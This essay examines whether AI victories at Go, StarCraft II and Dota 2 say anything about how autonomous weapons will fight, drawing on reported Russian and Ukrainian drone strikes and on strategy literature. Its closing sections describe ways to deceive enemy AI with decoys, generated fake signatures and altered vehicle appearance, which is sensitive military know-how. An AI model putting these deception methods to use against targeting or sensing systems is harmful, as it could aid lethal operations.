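# Limits of Game-Playing AI as an Analogy for Interacting Autonomous Weapons

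## What did the game-playing systems do, and what are interacting autonomous weapons?

Between 2016 and 2019, three artificial intelligence (AI) systems beat some of the strongest human players at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Go is an ancient board game. The other two are video games in which players command armies or teams of fighters in real time. Writers on military strategy have since used these victories to predict how autonomous weapons will fight. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The comparison is appealing because the machines won and because games like StarCraft involve scouting, supply and ambushes.

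A game also differs from a war in five ways that could undermine the comparison. Its rules are fixed and known, and they define what counts as winning. Players can start again as often as they like and practise against opponents who do not adapt to them. The result has no political consequences. Whether these differences matter, and to which predictions, depends on how the game-playing systems work.

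### Learning from reward

All three systems used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In a simple example, two pieces, a chaser and a runner, move on a five-by-five board. Each turn, both pieces move one square or stay put. If the chaser lands on the runner within twenty turns, the chaser scores +1 and the runner −1. Otherwise, the scores are reversed.

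The chaser's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. At first the policy is random, so every move is equally likely in every position. After each game that ends in a catch, the training program makes the chaser's moves slightly more probable in the positions where they occurred; after an escape, it makes them slightly less probable. Many of these adjustments are wrong, since a lucky catch also strengthens the bad moves that came before it. Over thousands of games, the errors tend to average out and the helpful moves become more probable. The programmers don't have to specify that a corner is a good place to trap a runner, because the policy can improve using only the score at the end of each game, called the *reward*.

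What the chaser learns depends on the runner it practises against. If the runner always goes left, the best policy is to wait on the left, but that policy is poor against other runners. The usual remedy is *self-play*, in which developers train the system against current or earlier copies of itself, so that its opponents improve at about the same pace as it does.

On a small board, the policy can be a table with one row for each position. Large games have far too many positions for a table, so a neural network is used instead. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability for each possible action. The policy in that paper was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers.

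### The Markov game

The standard model of such contests is the Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name "stochastic game". In symbols it is a list of parts:

$$G = (N, S, \{O_i\}, \{A_i\}, P, \{R_i\}, \rho_0)$$

$N$ is the set of players, which in the toy case are the chaser and the runner. $S$ is the set of states; in the chasing game, a state consists of the two positions and the number of turns left. $O_i$ is what player $i$ can observe, which may be all or part of the state. Some authors use the name "Markov game" only when every player sees the whole state. $A_i$ is the set of actions open to player $i$. The rules are $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ comes next when the players take the actions $a$ in state $s$. $R_i$ is the reward to player $i$, and $\rho_0$ gives the starting positions. "Markov" means that what happens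 next depends only on the present state and actions, not on how the game got there.

Each player has a policy, $\pi_i$, and wants to make its expected total reward as large as possible:

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other players, and $T$ is the last turn. The left-hand side depends on $\pi_{-i}$, so a policy can be judged only relative to the other players' policies. A game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses, and general-sum if both can gain or lose together. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

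Each of the five differences between a game and a war changes one part of this model. Fixed and known rules mean that $P$ and the lists of states and actions are fixed. If the board gains a hole after training, or the runner can now move two squares at a time, the policy no longer fits the game. The reward $R_i$ defines winning. In a war nobody supplies that number, and two officers on the same staff may disagree about whether a hill was worth taking. Replay depends on $\rho_0$, from which the program draws a new starting position when a game ends, with every player alive again. A fixed opponent is one whose policy $\pi_{-i}$ stays the same whatever player $i$ does.

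The absence of political stakes is harder to place because $G$ has no term for them. $J_i$ adds up rewards only until turn $T$, but a war also has payoffs outside that sum, such as those that follow when an ally changes sides, a government falls or the enemy decides to escalate. One could write the full payoff as $U_i = J_i + V_i$, where $V_i$ is the value to player $i$ of everything the fighting changes elsewhere. In Go, $V_i$ is small and consists of things like prize money and hurt pride.

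Keeping the parts separate also shows that "war is not a game" covers several objections, each of which may undermine some predictions but not others. For example, a policy might cope well with a changed $P$ and still pursue the wrong $R_i$.

### Three victories

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player has around 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, according to Berner and colleagues, so no computer can search every continuation. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players. It then improved the network with reinforcement learning through self-play, and trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with tree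 search, a method that concentrates on the promising continuations. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of eighteen international titles, by four games to one. Go is the least warlike of the three games because both players see the whole board and move in turn.

StarCraft II is much closer to a battle. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and directs up to hundreds of units at once, seeing little of the enemy beyond what those units can see. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimate that a player has roughly $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. Their system, DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), first learned to imitate people by predicting their actions in recorded games. After that stage alone, it ranked above 84% of human players. It was then trained to win through reinforcement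 learning.

In a game like this one, plain self-play, in which a system always trains against its latest self, can cycle through strategies without improving. This happens because strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The DeepMind team therefore trained a league of policies together. The main policies played against themselves and against past and present members of the league, with extra games against the opponents that beat them most often. Other members, called "exploiters", trained only to find weaknesses in the main policies or in the league as a whole. For both games and weapons, an exploit is a way of winning or scoring that uses a weakness the designers or opponents did not foresee. The main policies met these exploits during training and learned to withstand them.

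DeepMind then entered AlphaStar in the game's public online rankings under anonymous accounts. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with each of the game's three races (the factions a player can choose), and Vinyals and colleagues reported that it rated above 99.8% of ranked players. AlphaStar did not have to beat a reigning champion to earn this rating.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls one "hero" and a team wins by destroying a building in the enemy's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, which at the system's rate of play meant about 20,000 decisions. OpenAI, an American company, used five copies of a single policy, one for each hero. It trained the policy by self-play, with 80% of games against the latest version and 20% against older ones. The system played a somewhat reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes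 and without a few items. Hand-written scripts handled some choices, such as the order in which heroes bought equipment.

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. OpenAI opened the system to the public a few days later, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

The strategy debate still relies on the three victories of 2016 to 2019, although game-playing AI has advanced since then. Programs that beat any human at chess or Go in ordinary play now run on a good home computer. In 2022, other systems reached expert level at Stratego, a game with hidden pieces, and at Diplomacy, in which players negotiate. Much of the research has since moved to general-purpose models. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, follows instructions in three-dimensional video games, including some it never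 trained on.

### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

States have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian news item on a drone test, reports that the United Nations disarmament office acknowledges this. The most often cited criterion is that the weapon works without human direction or intervention. A more precise test is who selects the target, and the United States Department of Defense has used a definition of this kind since 2012. That definition does not mention learning or AI. The Phalanx, a gun that navies have mounted on ships since about 1980, meets it without a neural network because its automatic mode can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile without human help.

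Most of the AI-equipped drones over Ukraine are not fully autonomous, because a human pilot picks the target by video link. Software takes over for the "last mile" and holds the drone on course if the link fails. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of New York Times reporting, describes this guidance as the only use of machine vision that had reached a large scale by August 2026. Software that selects targets is also gradually coming into use. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that identifies and selects targets independently.

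Ukraine has experimented too. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that, in a one-off test two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. The evidence that the quadcopters killed them is thin because, according to InternetUA, the testers inferred it from a couple of bodies that piloted drones found afterwards.

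In the best-documented case, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. According to the fullest account, the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Near the station, the drone selected its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, and then flew into a wall. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths.

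Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both rely on the Times and add no separate evidence about the strike. The Times relies on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who found no antennas on the drones and no radio signals from the attacking group of about six. These findings alone would prove little, since a drone flying to preset coordinates needs no antenna either. The investigators recovered stronger evidence from the onboard computer, which held images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

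Only the Ukrainian side has publicly described that code. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the computers in two recovered drones were its Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars, but a photograph cannot show what software a module was running. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. But *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) described large-scale use of autonomous Molniya drones in the city on 3 July, three days before the deaths, citing the Ukrainian drone specialist known as "Flash", so nobody devised the explanation afterwards to fit the casualties.

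The claim therefore looks sound if read narrowly. People chose the gas station and software selected the object within it, but the software probably did not select the three people who died.

The practice has since spread. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. It adds that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, using widely available computers that cost about $100. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

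These accounts mostly describe image recognition combined with a flight path. A recogniser learns what a propane tank looks like from thousands of pictures. The system that beat OG learned how to respond to an opponent by winning and losing games, so it has less in common with the drones over Zaporizhzhia than the label "AI" suggests.

### Homing is not interaction

If the runner on the five-by-five board follows a fixed path round the edge, the chaser still has to react to the runner's position, but there is only one policy. A programmer could write the runner's path into the rules, $P$, as if the runner were a moving wall. A weapon that homes on a target is in much the same position. The propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia did not respond to the drone. A heat-seeking missile may follow a turning aircraft, but a human pilot is flying that aircraft.

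Interacting autonomous weapons are autonomous weapons of opposing sides that sense and respond to one another. Each weapon's action changes what the other senses, which affects what the other does next. This loop can run many times before a person notices. In the notation of the Markov game, the result is $J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, but the designer of the first weapon has written only $\pi_1$. Trials against passive targets can show how that weapon behaves on a range, but not how the two weapons will behave together. DeepMind and OpenAI never faced quite this problem in training because they controlled the policies on both sides of the game.

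The war in Ukraine has produced cases that come close to interaction between autonomous weapons. Ukrainian interceptors already meet Russian attack drones in the air. But *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (Rushton, 2026) describes a Russian advantage that comes from a jet engine, a response engineers made between raids rather than one a drone computes in flight. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) describes a closer case, citing an adviser to Zelenskyy who says that Russian drones knocked off target by the defence now strike wherever they happen to be. Where such a drone lands depends on both sides' equipment, and neither side chooses the spot. Full interaction would need a policy on each side responding to the other without a person in between. Both armies have now tested weapons that select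 their own targets, but none of these accounts records two such weapons meeting.

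## What do strategy writers conclude from the games?

Writers on strategy draw four different predictions from the games, often within one article. The *performance claim* is that AI will outfight or outcommand humans in war as it has in games. The *novelty claim* is that military AI will find tactics no human would have tried. The *brittleness claim* is that it will fail when conditions differ from its training. The *interaction claim* is that opposing autonomous systems will together behave in ways neither side foresaw. These claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept one while rejecting another. For example, a weapon that excels in training could be useless in fog, and two reliable weapons that use only familiar tactics could still cause a disaster when they meet.

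### Better commanders

Paul Scharre's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) makes the fullest case for the performance claim. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, notes that both sides in StarCraft II and Dota 2 have access to the same units, resources and information. He reasons that if the machine still wins, its advantage must lie in how it processes information, decides and acts, which soldiers call command and control. He concludes that machines "can dramatically outperform humans in command and control" and that this could be a major advantage in war.

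The reasoning resembles a controlled experiment in which the armies are equal and only the commander changes, but the human and AI commanders also received information differently. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five received the state of the game as about 16,000 numbers, including the position and health of the units it could see. A human player had to find the same facts by looking at a screen. The matches therefore partly measured the benefit of clean data, which is seldom available on battlefields.

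Scharre attributes the machines' advantage to several traits, including speed and precision. OpenAI Five countered attacks faster than people could, even though its designers had added a 200-millisecond delay to match human reactions, and its heroes dealt just enough damage to kill an enemy. A program can also monitor a whole map at once, while a person watches one part of it, and it makes few careless errors. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who played against AlphaStar, said afterwards that he had realised how much his own game relied on forcing mistakes.

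Some of these traits mattered less to the victories than others. DeepMind gave the version of AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster a human-like camera view and capped its rate of action, so it did not need whole-map vision or inhuman speed to beat nearly everyone. Shared information, by contrast, did help OpenAI Five coordinate. Its heroes were controlled by copies of one policy that received nearly the same inputs, so none of them had to tell the others what it saw. Scharre describes the heroes as separate team members under different AI players, which makes their teamwork sound more remarkable than it was. A swarm of drones would lose much of this shared information once an enemy jammed its radio links.

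The last trait is calculated risk. AlphaGo played safe once it was ahead, because its designers had rewarded it for winning, regardless of the margin. OpenAI Five would attack with a badly wounded hero when the odds favoured it. Scharre infers that AI systems switch between boldness and caution as the situation requires, and are not bolder or more cautious than people in general. This is a fair reading of the games, but risking a hero in Dota 2 is less serious than risking a pilot, because a hero who dies comes back after a short wait.

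Scharre accepts that the specific algorithms and tactics would not carry over to combat, but he expects the traits to. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, is more cautious about how far up the chain of command these traits will reach. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he expects AI's immediate role to be tactical, though with important strategic effects, and points to networked computer agents that can act in very rapid sequence under uncertainty. His 2021 book *I, Warbot* argues that machines lack the body and the emotions that shape human judgment about war, for better and for worse. Emma Salisbury's review, *Warbots* (2021), sums up the division in its subtitle, "Tactically Brilliant, Strategically Naive".

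In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne put current general-purpose models into simulated nuclear crises and observed what they chose. His reason was that earlier writers had to theorise about machine reasoning without data on actual machine decisions. Results from a simulation may still not apply to the real world, but the problem is smaller here because a simulated crisis has more in common with a real one than Go has.

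### Move 37

Writers support the novelty claim mostly with one move in Go. Experts at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol for a mistake. Scharre reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it, and that Lee got up and left the room. Scharre also cites Libratus, a poker program that sometimes bet twenty times the size of the pot, and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a StarCraft professional who said that AlphaStar showed him strategies he had not thought of.

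Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, base a theory of command on the same move. Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College and Dustin Blair is an Army officer. They predict that advanced AI will have "strategic acuity", meaning judgment far more creative and effective than people's in certain complex domains. They propose that the more creative a recommendation is, the less a commander will understand it at first. A general may then have to carry out a plan that seems foolish, as William Sherman did in 1863 when Ulysses Grant left his supply lines behind to take Vicksburg.

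Most moves that look like mistakes are mistakes. Spectators learned that AlphaGo's move 37 was a good one when AlphaGo went on to win the game. Hill and Blair recognise that a commander can't wait for the result, so they suggest a check borrowed from artillery crews, who fire only when independently calculated solutions match. Several separately developed AIs would analyse the same problem. A recommendation would pass if they agreed, and a human would step in if they did not.

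Artillery crews, however, check each other's arithmetic against well-known physics. AI systems that learned from similar data, or in the same faulty simulation, may agree because they share an error. Requiring consensus could also discard the kind of move that Hill and Blair want to keep, because the other systems are most likely to object when one finds a really new plan.

### How a board game reached the generals

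The game analogy has influenced armed forces whether or not it is sound. Elsa Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) documents this influence in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA has traditionally modernised by studying other countries' wars, but Kania found its thinking about AI "influenced not by a war but by a game". After Lee's defeat, the PLA held high-level seminars on AlphaGo. Its strategists saw the match as a turning point because they thought it showed that AI could do analysis and planning comparable to what war requires. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human minds and a person in the decision loop becomes a liability.

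A workshop at the Chinese Academy of Military Science concluded that AI could devise better stratagems than a human "in a game that can be compared to a war-game", according to an article in The Economist relayed by the American Go E-Journal. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Automation Will Change Sea Power* (2019) asserts a strong analogy between Go and military war games. Both compare a game with a war game, which is itself a simplified model of war, usually with rules, turns and an umpire. Neither comparison shows how well the game or the war game represents war.

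American officials have also used Go to explain how Chinese leaders think. Kelsey Atherton reported in C4ISRNET in 2019 that several speakers did this at a single Army symposium. He objected that decades of improvement at Go, by people and by programs, had produced no strategic insight, and that StarCraft would at least be a more useful game to study. His objection is about what Go reveals of a rival state, so it does not affect Scharre's argument about what machines can do.

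In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), James Johnson extends the analogy furthest, to nuclear command. He recounts AlphaGo's surprising move and AlphaStar's victory over a leading professional, and concludes that existing algorithms would probably be enough to automate more of command and control. Nothing in the article connects the victories to that conclusion, and in a footnote to the same passage he says that such successes in a virtual environment are unlikely to be repeated in a system as complex and subject to chance as nuclear command.

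His main argument still holds despite the footnote, because it is about how people respond to AI. Johnson expects that once AI can play war games at or above the human level, planners will treat its decisions as equal or superior to their own, even when nobody can explain them. Psychologists call this tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking *automation bias*. US Army investigators found that it contributed to accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence crews fired on friendly aircraft over Iraq. If Johnson is right, AI's success at Go can affect nuclear command even if the two are nothing alike, as long as the people in charge believe they are similar.

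Some newer evidence supports this. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a planning game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team asked a language model for a plan. The plan ignored limits on resources. The team noticed half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The same mistake can happen on a larger scale. In a shorter version of his article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson recalls VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn of an American first strike. It was fed biased data, and its output increased the Kremlin's fear of such an attack.

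### Failing alone and failing together

Scharre argues that game-playing systems are brittle, even though they perform well. In one exhibition match, OpenAI let the audience choose the machine's heroes, and the audience chose a bad team. OpenAI Five kept using its familiar tactics, which did not suit the new heroes, and played poorly. Libratus had not worked out some parts of its game, and its makers had to fill the gaps overnight. Scharre warns that such weaknesses could be fatal in combat. They do not contradict his claim about performance, which applies only to play under familiar conditions.

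Other writers use the games mainly as a warning. The Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* cites AlphaGo as an example of how well machines do in controlled and simulated environments, in contrast to new and uncertain ones. Johnson had also grown more sceptical two years after his article on nuclear command. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), he says that systems that excel at StarCraft II are "found wanting" when they face the political and moral questions of command, such as when to sue for peace. "War is not a game", he writes, because an adversary will try to change the rules or invent new ones.

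The famous matches all pitted an AI against human players (Lee Sedol, MaNa and OG), so none of them tested two machines built by rival developers against each other. In the notation of the Markov game, they measured $J_1(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{human}})$, while the interaction claim is about $J_1(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{AI}'})$, where a different developer built the second system. Even if AlphaGo's victory proved that a machine will outplay a general, it would not show what two such machines would do to each other.

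Writers who make the interaction claim therefore tend to draw it from sources other than the games. Johnson takes his version from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents. Perrow argued that failures are hard to foresee and stop in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another with no slack between them. Johnson suggests that many fast algorithms acting together could have both properties, and that small changes in conditions could then produce large and erratic effects. He compares this to two medical treatments that together do far more than a double dose of either.

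One writer does use a game to suggest that interaction could have a calming effect. In a commentary on chess for War on the Rocks, an American defence website, the writer argues that if perfect play in managing escalation leads to a stalemate, as it may in chess, then superhuman advice on both sides could push a limited war towards one. But the writer adds that perfect play in war might lead to victory instead, and that computers sometimes drive human players away from perfect play. In the 2018 world championship, for example, the challenger Fabiano Caruana left the expected line of a famous opening on his tenth move.

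The performance claim could also help bring about the situation that the interaction claim describes. *US Naval War College Conference on Artificial Intelligence Looks to Move Beyond the Hype*, the college's account of an October 2019 meeting, reports remarks by Connor McLemore, a naval flight officer. He said that a navy that slows or simplifies its systems so that people can understand them may lose to an opponent that does not. He thought some situations might call for "unrestrained AI", which decides faster than a human can follow. If two navies both reason this way, their unrestrained systems will eventually meet, even if both navies are wrong to expect an advantage from them.

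### Testing an analogy

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out a way to assess such arguments in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). One of her examples compares a gas to a collection of billiard balls. Balls and molecules both move and collide, and Hesse called these known likenesses the *positive analogy*. Features that only the balls have, such as colour, make up the *negative analogy*. Features not yet settled either way form the *neutral analogy*, which makes the comparison useful because it suggests what to look for next.

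Besides likenesses, Hesse required that the features be causally connected in the model and that no known difference remove something essential to the connection. Suppose a feature $F$ explains why the machine won a game. It is reasonable to predict a similar win in war if war also has $F$ and nothing in the negative analogy stops $F$ from working there. Physicists could ignore the colour of the balls because colour does not affect how they bounce, but they could not have ignored glue on the balls, because glue would.

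This test supports one part of the performance claim better than the other. AlphaStar benefited from making few careless errors, and such errors also do harm in war, so this advantage plausibly carries over. The case for precise fire is less certain. In Dota 2, precise fire depended on knowing where an enemy was and how much damage he could take, and the game supplied both numbers. It is not yet known whether sensors can supply them in combat, and the answer will probably differ between a missile over open sea and a drone in a ruined town.

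The novelty claim depends on fast, accurate trials. AlphaGo could find an unfamiliar move because the rules of Go fix exactly what follows from any move, so it could examine many continuations before choosing a move. Flight simulators come fairly close to this because the physics is well understood. In AlphaDogfight, a simulated air-combat contest, the winning program favoured head-on shots that pilots are not allowed to practise. No comparable simulator exists for how coalitions hold together or fall apart. The games are therefore much better evidence that AI will find new manoeuvres than that it will have the "strategic acuity" Hill and Blair describe.

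The differences between games and war strengthen the argument about brittleness. If a new choice of heroes was enough to spoil OpenAI Five's play, and war changes far more than that, then failure in war becomes more likely. Later systems may be less brittle, since SIMA 2 can follow instructions in games it never trained on, but this is not settled. Of the four claims, the one about interaction has the weakest support from the famous matches, because those matches lack the kind of interaction it describes. This gap in the evidence is no reason to think the claim is false.

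### Does war need a different logic?

Some critics would say this sorting is wasted effort because an essential difference defeats the analogy from the start. For Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, that difference is in the logic of command. They argue that commanders need *abduction*, inferring the best explanation of what they observe, while machine learning relies on *induction*, generalising from past cases.

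Suppose an enemy convoy has left at dawn every day for a month. Induction suggests that it will leave at dawn tomorrow. If no convoy comes, a commander may guess that the enemy has discovered the observation post, even though nothing like it has happened before. The Duke of Wellington thought that the whole business of war was "to find out what you don't know by what you do". Hunter and Bowen hold that induction and this kind of guessing are not interchangeable, so more data and computing power will not help. They direct much of this argument at Payne and at Keith Dear, a British air force officer whose 2019 article "AI and Decision-Making" they cite repeatedly in disputing the case for AI in command.

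Wilcox and Metcalf tried to illustrate the limitation with an exercise from July 2025, in which student strategists had to set American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. The students had help from Donovan, a system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither did the model's answers. Wilcox and Metcalf take the model's omission as a failure of abduction, but the students did not bring up Taiwan either, and only the lead facilitator noticed. Since the students and the model failed in the same way, the exercise cannot show that people have an ability the model lacks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was also already old when the article appeared.

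Induction is a fair description of how a neural network learns, by adjusting its numbers to fit examples, but it is also doubtful that this tells us what the trained network can do. Recent mathematics bears directly on that question. "The Mathocalypse", by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026), describes a set of results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, including an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximations even slightly is prohibitively hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

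Aaronson also reports an AI-generated method that multiplies whole numbers in very slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of digits. The mathematician David Harvey writes in a note on the algorithm (October 2026) that experts had widely believed this bound to be the best possible. A system that could only extend the patterns in its training data would have been unlikely to find a faster method. This makes it hard to maintain Wilcox and Metcalf's claim that such models will "by design" inhibit novel recommendations.

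But a proof, like a game, has a checkable definition of success. According to Aaronson, OpenAI released the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for Lean, a program that checks that every step of a proof follows. A search can try a huge number of bad ideas if a quick and reliable check rejects them. A commander often has to test a guess about what lies behind a hill by sending people over it. Inventing a construction also differs somewhat from explaining an observation. The proof therefore refutes the view that machine learning cannot produce anything new, but Hunter and Bowen's conclusion about command could still be true because war has no such checker.

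Hunter and Bowen's second argument is weaker. In a note on Payne, they call *undecidability* the biggest hurdle for AI in command. A type of question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer every case of it correctly. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to carry out any computation, so no procedure can always work out who will win. But Magic has published rules and a clear winner, and people play it well. Undecidability cannot separate war from games if a game has it too, and nobody has shown that human commanders are exempt from it.

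Adam Aycock and William Glenney reject the analogy on more practical grounds. They set out to design an AI system for naval commanders, called "Mahan in a box" after the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, and studied the programs that had won at chess, Go and poker to see what they could use. They concluded that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy", a line Hunter and Bowen quote with approval. Hoffman (2022) quotes their reasons in *AI at War*, a review of the book that contains their chapter. Data in war is hard to get and the enemy obscures it. The rules are unclear and any side may change them, feedback is rare and slow, and the definition of success is "cloudy at best".

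These are the kind of differences Hesse's test requires, and each can be checked against a particular use of AI. Aycock and Glenney do not apply them to every use. They found many narrow AI products that could support tactical tasks, and Glenney told the U.S. Naval War College conference that tools such as photo recognition may help win a battle but will do little for a commander who has to win the campaign. Hunter and Bowen think even this overstates what AI can do.

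For autonomous weapons, Aycock and Glenney's concession matters more than their rejection. An interceptor drone has to reach another drone, which doesn't require understanding the purpose of the war. Their reasons therefore count heavily against an AI admiral but much less against a machine with a task like that. Some of their reasons also support other predictions. For example, if any side can change the rules, a commander has less reason to trust a policy that learned the old ones, because it is more likely to fail.

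## Does it matter that a game's rules are fixed and known?

People who say that war has no fixed rules may mean that a side can do something nobody had listed as possible, that a familiar action can have unfamiliar results, or that a new kind of object can appear on the battlefield. The chasing game shows why it helps to separate these meanings. If the runner can suddenly jump two squares, its list of actions, $A_i$, has grown. If the board ices over and a step sometimes carries a piece one square too far, the list is the same but the consequences, $P$, have changed. If somebody puts down a dummy that looks like the runner, the board holds a new kind of object, which the chaser's record of the state has no way to represent.

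Engineers can prepare a policy for altered consequences by varying the rules during training. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five's heroes began their training games with random changes to their speed, armour and health. Similarly, a chaser trained on many kinds of ice should cope with most ice. But engineers can vary only the quantities they have thought of, so they won't vary the number of dummies if they believe the game has none.

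### Hidden information and unknown objects

StarCraft II doesn't answer this objection, even though its players see little of the enemy, because they only have to guess which of the known possibilities is true. An unseen base may hold tanks or aircraft, and there may be two or twenty of them, but the full list of units is public. One of the game's races can even create illusory copies of units as decoys, but every serious player knows that it can.

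A player who reasoned perfectly about hidden information would keep a *belief*, $b(s)$, which is a probability for every state the game could be in. After each new observation $o$, the player would update it:

$$b'(s') \propto \Pr(o \mid s') \sum_{s \in S} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum uses the rules to predict the next state from the old belief, and $P$ accounts for the opponent's likely moves. The factor in front then gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely.

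Suppose the runner is equally likely to be in the left or the right corner, and the chaser can see only the left one, where there is a runner-shaped piece. If $S$ contains no dummies, the runner is on the left with probability 1. Now suppose $S$ includes dummies, and there is an even chance that one is in the corner without the runner. The chaser would certainly see the shape if the runner were on the left, and would see it half the time if the runner were on the right, so the probability that the runner is on the left is two in three. The chaser sees the same thing in both cases but reaches a different conclusion because the list of possible states differs. A state missing from $S$ has zero probability, and further observation cannot change that.

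The networks in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned a shortcut from experience instead of calculating this formula. The shortcut has a similar limit, because training cannot reward a good response to something that never appears in it.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, an American research institute, has studied how an army could exploit this limit. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that looks, although American commanders have expected for decades that sensors and computers would lift the "fog of war". One reason AI may favor the hiding side is a technique in which one network produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves from the other's results. The technique is best known for producing photographs of people who do not exist, but an army could use it to imitate the radar or heat signature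 of a missile launcher.

A false launcher is only a wrong value for a known variable, like the illusory units in StarCraft. Geist and Blumenthal also give a more extreme example, a computer-generated picture that looks at first like an ordinary room but contains no recognisable objects. They suggest that armies could use decoys, fake radio traffic and real equipment to create the same effect on a battlefield, so that neither software nor human analysts could interpret the sensor data. They call an automated planner for such deceptions a "fog of war machine". Detecting the fakes would require genuine examples to compare them with, and the hiding side can spoil these by adding fake-looking details to its real signals.

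Geist developed the idea in his 2023 book on AI and nuclear deterrence. Insight Turkey's review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes his notion of "engineered multistability", in which a country arranges a scene to support several reasonable interpretations, none of which the enemy can confirm. In terms of the formula, this spreads the enemy's belief over many states instead of concentrating it on a wrong one.

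More sensors will not necessarily help. In another review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) explains that an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, which has to come from outside the data. Lin also relays Geist's argument, based on computational complexity, that each extra piece of data can add more work than extra computing power can handle. This argument is less useful for distinguishing war from games, because it would also apply to a large enough game with published rules. Lin adds that it holds only for the worst cases, and that ordinary battlefields may be easier.

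Geist's case rests mostly on theory, and deception has drawbacks. Decoys use up resources that could go into fighting, and a trick the enemy sees through can be worse than none. Armies are nonetheless preparing for this kind of contest. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that Chinese forces are learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them.

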